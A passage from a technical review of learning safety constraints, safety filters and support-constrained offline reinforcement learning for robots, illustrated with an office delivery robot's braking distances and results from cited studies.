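Qadri and colleagues point out that earlier work often used agile systems, for which the tube and the failure set are nearly the same. This made it seem that the learner recovers the failure set. The similarity between the two sets may also help explain some successful transfers. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports learning a constraint on a simulated four-legged robot and applying it to a simpler robot that moves as a point, and to the four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Agents trained with this constraint reached expert-level performance. The paper is motivated by constraints that belong to the environment, such as a speed limit that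 applies to all vehicles, and these do carry over between agents.

In their maze experiments, Zhang and colleagues simulated a vehicle with momentum but scored the learned maps at zero velocity. A vehicle at rest outside an obstacle can stay where it is, so at zero velocity the tube is no larger than the failure set. The overlap scores therefore don't show whether the forbidden region grows with speed as it should.

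### One door, different brakes and speeds

Qadri and colleagues also analyze what happens when engineers train a policy for one system with a constraint learned from another. They assume that the more agile system's tube lies inside the less agile system's. Their paper contains no braking distances, so the following figures are illustrative and apply its reasoning to the office robot.

With the old brakes, which slow the robot at 1 m/s², the zone of inevitable collision in front of a closed door is 0.5 meters deep at 1 m/s and 4.5 meters deep at 3 m/s. These depths equal the stopping distances given earlier. Stronger brakes that slow the robot at 3 m/s² reduce the depth at 3 m/s to 1.5 meters.

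The effect of a mismatch depends on how the owner uses the constraint. A runtime check tests only the current state and brakes as hard as it can once the constraint forbids that state. A planner treats the forbidden states as obstacles and uses a model of its own robot's braking to stay out of them.

| Source of the constraint | Robot that uses it, at 3 m/s | Runtime check | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
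| Weak brakes | Strong brakes | Brakes at 4.5 m, 3 m sooner than necessary | Starts slowing at 4.5 m |
| Strong brakes | Weak brakes | Brakes at 1.5 m, hits the door at 2.4 m/s | Brakes at 4.5 m, stops in time |
| Weak brakes at 1 m/s, position only | Weak brakes | Brakes at 0.5 m, hits the door at 2.8 m/s | Brakes at 5 m, stops half a meter short |

A constraint learned from a robot with weak brakes makes a robot with strong brakes start slowing 3 meters earlier than necessary. The planner has to follow the weak robot's braking curve, which takes 3 seconds over the last 4.5 meters. With its own brakes, the robot could cover that distance in 2 seconds, so it loses a second at every closed door. Qadri and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that the policy becomes overly conservative. They add that the new system may have no policy that satisfies the old constraint.

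When the strong robot's constraint is applied to the weak robot, a runtime check acts 3 meters too late. The planner avoids this error because its model includes the robot's weak brakes. If the robot started braking at 4.4 meters, it would still be moving when it reached the door, and it would enter the strong robot's forbidden zone just before reaching it.

A constraint that forbids a moderately agile robot's tube rules out nothing that a less agile robot could safely do. The less agile robot must stay out of its own tube to remain safe, and that tube contains the moderately agile robot's tube. Qadri and colleagues conclude that the constraint will make the less agile robot too cautious, but this doesn't follow from their nested tubes. They agree that no safe options are lost when the constraint comes from a system so agile that its tube equals the failure set. In general, a planner with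 an accurate model stays safe if the forbidden region contains the whole failure set, and it loses no safe options if the region lies inside its own robot's tube.

All of this depends on how accurately the planner models the brakes. If the model uses a deceleration of 3 m/s² but worn pads deliver only 1 m/s², the planner brakes as late as the runtime check does.

In the last row of the table, the brakes stay the same and only the speed changes. The learner's inputs included only positions, so it could express only the half-meter rule. Adding speed to the inputs makes a better rule possible, but the log still has no examples above 1 m/s. Suppose the learner finds the right depths at 0.5 m/s (0.125 meters) and 1 m/s (0.5 meters). A straight line through these points predicts 2 meters at 3 m/s, less than half of what the robot needs. The correct curve has to come from physics or new measurements.

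### What behavior under one set of dynamics can identify

The mathematical theory of when an inferred objective remains valid under new dynamics mostly concerns rewards. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) assumes that the learner knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. The owner has the reverse problem, so the paper's theorems do not directly cover learned constraints. They are still relevant because in both problems the same behavior fits many different objectives.

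One source of this ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which changes the reward for action a in state s as follows:

r(s, a) → r(s, a) + η(s) − γE[η(s′)]

Here η is any function of the state, γ is the discount factor that gives later rewards less weight, and s′ is the next state. The added terms cancel over a trip, apart from a fixed amount that depends on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same and a learner cannot tell the two rewards apart by watching the expert. But the average E depends on where each action leads, and with new brakes the same command leads to a different next state. The terms then no longer cancel, and the learned reward can lead to the wrong behavior.

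Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward gives the right policy for all dynamics near the original ones, and for every constraint threshold, only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. Their theorem assumes that the expert's policy always includes some randomness. If the learner considers every possible reward function, a single expert's behavior cannot identify the reward that precisely unless there is only one state.

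A constraint that limits the expert's behavior adds further ambiguity. In one of their examples, an expert chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2, with a bonus for randomness. It would pick the better action 88% of the time, but a constraint caps this at 75%. It would also pick that action 75% of the time if the action were worth 20. A learner that ignores the cap infers from the 75% that the rewards differ by only about 1.1. When the cap is lifted, the expert moves to 88% but the learner's policy stays at 75%. Similarly, a log from a robot held at 1 m/s doesn't show how fast it would go without the limit.

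The researchers tested this in a 36-cell grid with two restricted areas. They measured error as the total difference between the shares of time the expert and the learner spent in each state-action pair. A learner that ignored the constraints had an error of 0.009 while they applied and 0.28 after they were lifted. A learner that accounted for the constraints and considered only rewards at the edge of the grid had an error of about one ten-millionth after they were lifted. Restricting the possible rewards made the answer unique. The experiment varied the constraint thresholds but not the dynamics.

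In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) also find a trade-off between simplifying constraint inference and making the result general.

### Demonstrations under varied dynamics

If demonstrations under one set of dynamics leave the objective ambiguous, the owner can collect demonstrations under several different ones. For example, the robot could carry light parcels one week and heavy ones the next, since a heavier load lengthens its stopping distance.

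Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how different two experts' dynamics must be for a recovered reward to transfer to new dynamics. Earlier theory gave a yes-or-no condition for experts who share a reward, but it assumed that the learner knows their policies exactly. The paper's counterexample has two states, two actions and a reward for being in one of the states. Transitions are almost entirely random in both sets of dynamics, so the experts' actions have little effect. The reward with its sign reversed fits both experts' behavior almost perfectly, even though the yes-or-no condition holds. Under new dynamics in which actions do matter, optimizing the reversed reward produces very bad behavior.

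They replace the condition with an angle θ that measures how differently the two sets of dynamics constrain the reward. If the learned reward explains both experts to within an error ε̂, its error under any other dynamics is at most

ε = ε̂ / [C sin²(θ/2)]

where C depends on the problem. They confirmed the trend in a grid with wind, where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Rewards carried over better to a south wind when the winds were stronger. With only one expert, they can guarantee a small error only for dynamics close to the expert's own.

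The guarantee is weak in practice because C can be tiny. For a common choice of randomness bonus, one factor in the bound is the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With four actions and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that this is a worst-case bound and might be improved.

Choosing the dynamics well reduces the number of demonstrations needed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that first cycles through the available dynamics, then collects demonstrations under those expected to add the most information about the reward. With 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes whose goals were unreachable, because the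 expert's aimless wandering there showed that all the other cells were worth the same.

In another test, Villin and colleagues learned from 100 demonstrations and measured the worst error over 1,000 unseen dynamics. It was 0.18 when they learned under a single set of dynamics and 0.03 when they cycled through ten diverse sets. They also prove that some error can remain, however many demonstrations the learner collects, if an aspect of the reward matters under the new dynamics but none of the available dynamics reveal it. The owner could learn about braking under load from trips with heavy parcels at 1 m/s, but no number of slow trips would reveal something that matters only at 3 m/s, such as wheels starting to slip. The experiments covered small problems with finitely many states.

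### Intersecting the learned constraints

As future work, Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set itself by learning one constraint for each of several systems and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. Each constraint forbids a tube of states that contains the failure set, so the intersection of the tubes contains it too, and should approximate it if the systems differ enough.

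In the corridor, the gain depends entirely on the robot with the best brakes. At 3 m/s, the intersection of a 4.5-meter zone and a 1.5-meter zone is just the 1.5-meter zone, so the weakly braking robot's demonstrations add nothing. Shrinking the zone to half a meter would require demonstrations from a robot that brakes at 9 m/s². The method helps more when the systems have different strengths. If one robot brakes well and another swerves well, each can escape some states that trap the other, so the intersection of their tubes is smaller than either tube.

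The intersection also accumulates dangerous errors, because it permits any state that even one constraint wrongly permits. If three learned constraints each miss 10% of the failure set, and their errors are independent, the intersection misses about 27% of it. The intersection tends to remove mistaken prohibitions, unless all the demonstrators share the habit that caused them. Even a perfect failure set is useless as a runtime check, because the robot has already hit the door by the time it enters the set. The owner therefore needs a planner with an accurate model of the new robot.

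### Features that do not depend on the dynamics

Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning the constraint from features chosen to mean the same thing for every system. They add the condition that the new system must be able to match the expert's behavior as measured by those features.

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) comes closest to testing this. In one task, a simulated robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15 degrees. Other tasks required keeping a set distance from a wall or a minimum contact force on a surface. In each task, the state included the constrained quantity, such as the tilt. The algorithm splits the expert's inferred reward into a part that explains progress toward the goal and a remainder, which it treats as the constraint.

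The constraint learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object carried over to objects of other shapes. The robot reached the goal with the object upright in up to 89.1% of trials, and the next best method was as much as 72% behind. The constraint also carried over from a bar to a T-shaped object on a real robot arm. The researchers trained a new policy for each new situation, so the robot learned how the new object moved and could correct the tilt in time. The tray and arm stayed the same, so this was a smaller change than fitting a faster motor.

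Rules about the order of events can also carry over. When Cho and colleagues applied their learned temporal-logic rules in new environments, the agents violated the true rules in 7.8% of cases on average and earned 86% of the expert's reward, similar to what they achieved with the true rules.

For the office robot, a natural feature is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the door and a is the robot's own braking rate. The rule "keep this above zero" sets a minimum distance to the door of 4.5 meters for weak brakes and 1.5 meters for strong ones, without new demonstrations. The rule no longer depends on the old robot's brakes, but it requires the new robot's correct braking rate at 3 m/s. That rate can't be determined from the log, but it could be measured with a few emergency stops in an empty corridor.

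## Training a safety filter on safe data

A *safety filter* checks each action the candidate policy proposes and replaces those that would endanger the robot. Its core can be the distance left after an emergency stop, d − v²/(2a). With a correct filter, the owner could run a bold policy without retraining it, but such a filter is hard to build from a year of driving at 1 m/s.

### How a control barrier function works

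A *control barrier function* B assigns each state a number, which is zero or more inside a safe set and negative outside it. The function must also satisfy a condition on how fast it falls. In every safe state, the robot must have at least one action for which

dB/dt + kB ≥ 0

where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes under that action and k is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary B is large, so it may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set and always obeys the condition never leaves it.

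At each moment, the filter solves a small optimization problem:

minimize (u − u_candidate)² subject to dB/dt + kB ≥ 0

The candidate policy proposes the action u_candidate, and the motors receive the action u. If the proposed action meets the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest action that meets the condition. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) reports that a computer can solve for u about 1,000 times a second if the action enters the equations of motion linearly.

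For the office robot with its old brakes (a = 1 m/s²), B is d − v²/2, where d is the remaining distance to the door, and k is set to 1 per second. When the robot drives at a closed door with speed v and acceleration u, the condition becomes u ≤ B/v − 1. If the candidate policy tries to hold 3 m/s, the filter allows it until the door is 7.5 meters away. If the robot is still moving at 3 m/s when the door is 6 meters away, the filter makes it brake at 0.5 m/s². At the same speed and 4.5 meters, the filter makes it brake at the full 1 m/s². The runtime check described earlier would do nothing until 4.5 meters and then brake fully.

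This B is valid because full braking keeps it constant, so an acceptable action always exists. For most robots, nobody can write down such a formula. Castañeda and colleagues say it is hard to find a set that the robot can always stay inside, and then to find a function that satisfies the condition there. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate B.

### Learning the function from a log

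The training procedure penalizes the network whenever it breaks one of three requirements:

B > 0 at states labeled safe

B < 0 at states labeled unsafe

dB/dt + kB ≥ 0 for the recorded safe states and actions

The labels can come from a person, a simulator or a learned constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses a learned constraint to label simulated trajectories. In four simulated tasks, the resulting filters performed about as well as filters trained on the true labels. If the log contains no accidents and no such constraint is available, there is no data for the second requirement. Some earlier methods dealt with this by labeling the states around the edge of the data as unsafe.

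The training error is an average over recorded states. If the network is wrong on 1% of held-out states from the log, it will be wrong on about 1% of future states only if each kind of state occurs as often as it did in the log. The office log has no states above 1 m/s, so a low error doesn't show that the network is accurate for B at 3 m/s.

Tabbara and Sibai (2025) point out in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* that a filter also alters actions by design, so the robot follows different trajectories from those in the training data. Researchers often assume they can run the filter, label the new states, retrain, and repeat until the training states match those the robot reaches with the filter. On a real robot, this requires driving with a filter that is not yet fully trained.

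Guessing the missing labels is also risky. In principle, a state is safe if some action leads from it to a safe state. Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, observe that if the log doesn't cover a state, it probably doesn't cover the states one step later either, so the network's values for those later states are unreliable. They label a state safe only if some action leads to a state that is both safe and covered by the log. Under this rule, the office robot could count as safe at 1.1 m/s, since one step of braking returns it to 1 m/s. It would not count as safe at 3 m/s, because one step of braking leads only to another speed the log doesn't cover.

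### Counting unfamiliar states as unsafe

Most recent methods deal with missing data by keeping the robot away from states unlike those in the log. Other methods apply a similar restriction earlier, while training the candidate policy.

Castañeda and colleagues need only safe demonstrations, which can come from different tasks and need not be efficient. They train a network to estimate how likely the demonstrator was to take each action in each state. At each recorded state, they draw random actions, pick those the demonstrator was unlikely to take, simulate them for one time step, and label the resulting states unsafe. They train the barrier function to separate these states from the recorded ones. The method does not prove that the robot can stay inside the learned set.

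A single step of foresight may also be too little. A robot can take a familiar action and arrive in a state where every further action is unfamiliar. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, therefore score an action by the least familiar moment that must follow it:

G(s₀, a₀) = min over future actions of max over t of [−log P(sₜ, aₜ)]

P is the density of the training data, so −log P is large where data are scarce. If G is at most −log c, the robot can continue forever without the density dropping below c. The proof assumes that the robot's motion is deterministic and that G is exact. In practice, a network has to learn G from the same training data.

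Kang and colleagues show how the data source matters, using a system that spirals outward when left alone. When the data came from random actions centered on zero, the system could stay among well-covered states and actions only from a very small region. With data from a stabilizing controller, it could do so from most of the well-covered region. A cautious reference policy helps in the same way because it keeps returning to states it has visited before. Kang and colleagues also caution that a model can be inaccurate even on familiar inputs.

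### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar states

Tabbara and Sibai's *conservative control barrier functions* give unfamiliar states lower scores rather than labeling them unsafe outright. At each recorded safe state, the algorithm samples random actions, predicts where they lead using a learned model of the robot's motion, and adds a penalty that lowers the highest scores among the predicted states. The other training requirements keep up the scores of recorded safe states, so familiar states end up scoring higher than unfamiliar ones. Unlike Castañeda and colleagues' method, this method trains on both safe and unsafe trajectories.

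The researchers compared the filters on a simulated robot that steers around an obstacle using overhead images. The table averages results over three controllers, with 50 runs each. A run can count in both columns, since a robot may hit the obstacle and still reach the goal.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned barrier function | 60.0% | 14.0% |
| In-distribution barrier function | 96.0% | 34.7% |
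| Conservative barrier function | 79.3% | 1.3% |

Two of the controllers had learned by imitation. Adding the conservative filter reduced their collision rate from 29% of runs to 0%, and the rate at which they reached the goal from 95% to 90%.

When the robot received its exact position, the ordinary and conservative filters both prevented every collision, so the extra penalty made no difference. The in-distribution filter's success rate averaged 5.8%. Tabbara and Sibai attribute this to recorded trajectories that lay close together. An unlikely action from one trajectory often led to a state on a neighboring one, so the network was trained to treat that state as both safe and unsafe.

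They also tested simulated swimming and hopping robots that earn reward for speed but have a speed limit. The researchers count an average violation score below 1 as safe. For the swimmer, the conservative filter cut the score from 1.49 to 0.59 and reduced the reward by about 6%, while the ordinary filter raised the score to 2.34. With the most reckless controller, the conservative filter left the score above 1 for both robots. The method has no formal guarantee, and its datasets contained examples of speeding, which the office log does not.

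### Measuring what a learned simulator does not know

Robots that work from camera images often use a *world model*, a network that compresses each image into a short description and predicts how that description will change after an action. A safety filter can use these predictions to assess actions without the robot trying them. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show how the predictions can fail. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden region. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove into that region, it placed the car back in a safe location.

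UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree. This measure distinguishes uncertainty due to missing data from uncertainty due to randomness in the robot's motion. If it exceeds a threshold, UNISafe counts the predicted state as a failure, just like a visible accident. Inside the world model, it then computes the set of states from which the robot can still avoid both kinds of failure, and trains a backup policy to do so. The filter hands control to the backup policy when the proposed action would lead outside that set.

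In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Avoids known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Avoids unfamiliar states, trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
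| Avoids both (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

The third row represents an owner whose log contains no accidents, and there the arm still failed in 28% of runs. Adding examples of failure reduced this to 20%, but safe successes rose by only one percentage point because most of the prevented failures became timeouts. Seo and colleagues also tried two methods that lower the scores of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty, an approach related to Tabbara and Sibai's. The arm failed in 33% and 41% of runs with these methods, so the success of conservative scoring on simpler tasks may not carry over to tasks like this one.

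UNISafe sets its threshold by *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to set bounds that hold with a chosen probability, without a model of the data. The algorithm measures the disagreement on held-out trajectories and picks a threshold that most of them stay below. A new trajectory from the same source will also stay below it with at least the chosen probability. (Weighted versions can allow for a known change of source.) This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar behavior, but not how often the filter mistakes something unfamiliar for something familiar, which is the error that causes accidents.

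The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of threshold. In a test with a simulated car and 1,000 safe trajectories, the calibrated filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. When the threshold was raised by 0.3, the filter correctly classified only 43% of unsafe states.

### A filter trained on one policy and used on another

World-model filters usually learn from imagined trajectories of the backup policy, which acts only to stay safe. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found that this makes the filters unreliable at runtime, when they must evaluate the actions of a policy that is trying to do a task. For example, if a robot arm has to lift an open bag of candy, the backup policy may never grasp the bag, so the network that scores actions has almost no examples of what happens when the arm drags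 or lifts it.

Their remedy, LatentCBF, takes half of the imagined training trajectories from the backup policy and half from a policy that attempts the task. In a test on a real robot arm given a fixed, unsafe lifting motion, a version trained without this mixture moved erratically and spilled candy in 20% of trials. LatentCBF also trains its failure classifier to change its output gradually. An ordinary classifier jumps from "safe" to "failed" at the boundary, so the filter can hardly distinguish a slightly risky action from a harmless one until the last moment.

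The researchers then tested safety filters on a learned policy that, unfiltered, spilled the candy in 62% of 60 trials and lifted the bag successfully in the other 38%. A filter that switches fully to the backup policy prevented every spill, but the success rate stayed at 38% because the arm stalled in the remaining trials. LatentCBF also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%.

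The office robot's owner could also let the candidate policy drive at 3 m/s inside a world model. This would give the filter relevant examples without risking a collision. But a world model trained at 1 m/s may predict the wrong stopping distance at 3 m/s, and the filter would learn from those wrong examples.

### When the filter strands the policy

LatentCBF performed worst from one of its three starting positions, where the arm still stalled in 60% of trials. Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that the policy had not learned to handle.

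Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured this effect with an arm that sorted blocks while a person reached into the same workspace. A barrier-function filter steered the arm away from the person's hand, often into positions absent from the demonstrations, and the arm completed the task in 43% of runs. Römer and colleagues' own filter slows or stops the arm along its intended path. The arm succeeded in 80% of runs with this filter, about as often as with no filter. They left speed out of the policy's inputs so that slowing down would not itself give the policy unfamiliar inputs. The gap was larger in simulation, where the success rate was 4% with the barrier-function filter and about 70% with theirs.

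Braking does not help when a fixed obstacle blocks the path. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, studied this case with two vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run. With a barrier-function filter, it never did, but one model's success rate fell from 30% to 5% at putting a sponge in a basket and from 45% to 5% at closing a drawer. The other model's success rate fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task and did not fall on the sponge task.

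Huang and colleagues then replaced 150 of the 200 demonstrations for each task with ones that reached the goal by different paths. With the filter on, the models now completed 65% to 90% of runs without a collision. The filter was still necessary with these varied demonstrations. When the researchers switched it off for one model on the sponge task, the arm avoided collisions in only 65% to 80% of runs, even with familiar obstacles.

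In both studies the filter computed distances from measured positions, so it remained reliable when the policy did not. A filter learned from the same demonstrations as the policy could fail in the same places. If such a filter steered the office robot around an open door and onto unfamiliar floor, neither the policy nor the filter would have relevant data.

### Adjusting the filter from its own errors

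The filters that switch to a backup policy usually do so when the predicted safety value falls below a fixed threshold. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust this threshold while the robot runs. After each step, their algorithm recalculates the safety value using the newly observed state and records by how much the prediction was too high. It adds a margin to the threshold, large enough to have covered most of the past errors. The fraction of past errors that the margin may leave uncovered changes after every step. With the settings from the car experiment below:

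new fraction = old fraction + 0.05 × (0.2 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers the fraction by 0.04, which tends to widen the margin, and every other step raises it by 0.01. If the fraction starts at 0.2, the share of misses over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T, whatever the environment does, so at most 21.7% of the first 1,000 steps are misses.

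The researchers trained a filter for a simulated car at constant speed, then varied the speed randomly between zero and twice the original. In runs of about 600 steps, the learned safety value fell below the required minimum on 15.2 steps without a filter, 3.8 with a fixed threshold and 2.0 with an adaptive one. In a harder driving task with runs of 1,000 steps, it fell below the minimum on 287 steps without a filter, 140 with the fixed threshold and 20 with the adaptive one at its strictest setting. The filters also reduced the number of goals the car reached in this task, from 5.9 per run without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive one.

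Huriot and colleagues call their result a "soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee." It limits the long-run rate of misses, but not when they occur. After a little over 80 accurate predictions in a row, the fraction rises from 0.2 to above 1 and the margin drops to zero. About 25 consecutive misses could then occur before the algorithm forces a switch to the backup policy. A miss isn't always dangerous, since a prediction can be too optimistic while the robot is far from any hazard. But an office robot that has just crossed 50 meters of empty corridor would have its smallest margin when it reaches the stairs, where a single miss could make it fall.

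The guarantee also applies to the learned safety value, which may be wrong. The algorithm compares the network's prediction at one step with a value that depends on the same network's prediction at the next step. If the network doesn't detect a glass door, both values stay high and the algorithm records no miss until the robot hits the glass. The backup policy isn't certified as safe either.

### The cost of blocking the unfamiliar

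Huriot and colleagues object that UNISafe can keep a robot out of unseen regions even when they are harmless. This objection is serious for an owner who wants new behavior. The office robot's reference policy never accelerated at 1 m/s, so Castañeda and colleagues' procedure would treat acceleration at that speed as an unlikely action, simulate one step of it, and label 1.1 m/s unsafe. A neural network trained on these labels would reproduce the motor cap.

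Relaxing the definition of "unfamiliar" doesn't solve this. High speed in the empty corridor and the top step are both missing from the log, so no density threshold permits one while forbidding the other. A trained network will score them differently, but the difference depends on how the network extrapolates, not on which one is dangerous.

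## Keeping the new policy within the actions already tried

A safety filter corrects the candidate policy's actions while the policy runs. The owner can also restrict the candidate during training. A learning algorithm then uses the year of logged trips to look for a policy that delivers more parcels using only actions the old robot took. Researchers call learning from a fixed log, without new trials, *offline reinforcement learning*. Many of its methods are designed to control the error that arises when the algorithm evaluates actions missing from the log.

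### Why learned values overrate untried actions

Many of these algorithms learn a *value function* Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after action a in state s. For each logged step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount factor. The maximum covers every possible action in s′, including those nobody tried there. For these the network has to extrapolate, so some estimates are too high and others too low, and the maximum tends to pick one that is too high. The inflated value then becomes part of the target for the step before, and the error spreads backward through the log.

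In the office log, faster trips earn more and none ends in a crash. A network trained on this log may well predict that driving at 3 m/s would earn even more. A robot that learned by trial would drive at 3 m/s, hit a door and lower its estimate, but an offline algorithm never gets that correction.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. They trained two agents side by side on the same data from a simulated one-legged robot. One agent collected the data, and the other, which only learned from it, did much worse in every trial. When they gave an offline agent an expert's data, it soon chose actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged. More data does not fix the problem. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*,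 trained on expert datasets of various sizes and found large positive value estimates for policies whose actual returns were negative.

Safety costs have the same problem in reverse. An algorithm that learns the expected cost of violations and then looks for high reward at low cost will favor actions whose cost it underestimates. In an accident-free log, every recorded cost is zero, so training on it doesn't teach the network to predict a higher cost at 3 m/s.

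### Distribution constraints and support constraints

The usual remedy is to keep the new policy π close to the old policy β, in one of two senses:

distribution constraint: D(π, β) ≤ ε

support constraint: π(a | s) = 0 wherever β(a | s) = 0

D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, so a distribution constraint makes the new policy take each action about as often as the old one did. A support constraint lets the new policy take any action the old one took at all, no matter how often. In practice, methods replace the zero with a small threshold so that very rare actions do not count.

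A distribution constraint carries over the old policy's poor behavior. Kumar and colleagues point out that if the old policy acted almost at random, the new one must too, even when the data are good enough to learn something much better. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) show in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, for common choices of D, the new policy's expected reward can exceed the old policy's by at most a constant times √ε, even if the log contains the best possible behavior. A support constraint has no such limit. Under it, the robot could combine the quickest start from one trip with the best turn from another, but it could never drive at 3 m/s. A distribution constraint might occasionally allow that speed, depending on D. For example, if D is the total difference between the two policies' action probabilities, a small ε still allows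 a small probability of actions the old policy never took.

### BCQ, BEAR and their successors

Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm, BCQ, trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the log for a given state. The model generates several actions, a second network adjusts each by at most a fixed amount Φ, and the robot takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ imitates the log when the model generates one action and Φ = 0, but becomes ordinary value learning, with its extrapolation error, when the number of actions is very large and Φ is large. The researchers prove that a simpler version does at least as well as the old policy from any logged state if the problem has finitely many states and predictable outcomes and the log consists of complete trips.

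BCQ matched or outperformed the old policy in its original tests, but *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when a single policy had collected all the data, the methods of the time failed to outperform it. The office robot's data also comes from a single policy.

Kumar and colleagues consider BCQ's constraint too strict and designed BEAR to constrain only the support. BEAR draws a few actions from the log and a few from the new policy, and computes

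average similarity within each group, summed − 2 × average similarity between the groups

This quantity, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*, must stay small. With only four or five actions per group, it depends mostly on whether the new policy's actions lie near logged ones, and little on how often the old policy took each action. On data from a half-trained policy, BEAR earned more reward than BCQ and more than a version of itself with a standard distribution constraint. The case for treating this measure as a support constraint rests largely on experiments, an objection raised in *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

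Later work added proofs and better models of the old policy. In *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove that, without approximation or sampling errors, their method increases the policy's expected reward at every step until it reaches the best policy that uses only actions the old policy had some chance of taking. The proof doesn't rule out harms that the reward omits.

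The 2025 method of Mao, Qu and colleagues permits any action within a certain distance of a logged one, without modeling the old policy. If the owner set the distance to 0.1 m/s, a robot with a logged speed of 1.0 m/s could try 1.1 m/s. The distance is larger around logged actions that earned little reward. This makes sense because poor actions leave more room for improvement, but it doesn't account for how quickly the danger grows.

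Several recent methods use a *flow model*, a network trained on the log to turn random noise into an action. Engineers freeze this network and train a small second policy to choose the noise. If the flow model is accurate, any noise the second policy chooses produces an action within the old policy's support. *LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a policy can still fail. In a simple navigation task, the agent used only supported actions but got stuck against a wall because the value function had a false peak within the support. Rewarding the policy for making varied choices smoothed out the peak, and the agent then reached its target. With this change, the method had the best overall results of those compared on 40 simulated tasks.

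In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) trained a flow model on demonstrations for a robot hand, then improved the policy entirely in simulation. Average success on eight real tasks rose from 37.8% to 89.9%. The best version could also adjust each action slightly, so its support constraint was soft. Without any constraint, the policy learned to strike the table hard and trap a ball by exploiting errors in the simulated physics. On one task, a weak distribution constraint let the policy learn a dangerous strategy, while a strong one preserved the old policy's mistakes. The best setting succeeded in 60% of real trials, compared with 100% for the support constraint.

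Their method could only select behaviors that appeared in the demonstrations. A policy trained to grasp bottles learned to pinch a carrot because it sometimes pinched the bottle's neck, but one trained to grasp cups did not. The quality of the demonstrations mattered less than their variety. In a cube-grasping task, the improved policy succeeded in 40% of trials when all the demonstrations were clean, and in 100% when some of them included deliberate misses and recoveries. A cautious reference policy tends to produce clean data, without those misses and recoveries.

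### What 20 clean trials allow

Support constraints ignore how often the old policy took an action, and some methods are designed to do this. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) explains that in the method InAC, each logged action's training weight includes a factor of one over the old policy's probability of taking it. An action the old policy took 2% of the time gets a factor of 50. This keeps the new policy from copying how often the old policy took each action, but it does not add evidence about the rare action.

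Suppose the corridor wall has markers that the robot can read to correct its position estimate. In 1,000 logged encounters with a marker, the old policy stopped to read it 980 times (action A) and drove on without reading it 20 times (action B). No harm followed. Driving on saves time, so training pushes the new policy toward B. Because the old policy sometimes used B, a support constraint allows the new policy to choose it every time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.02 = 50.

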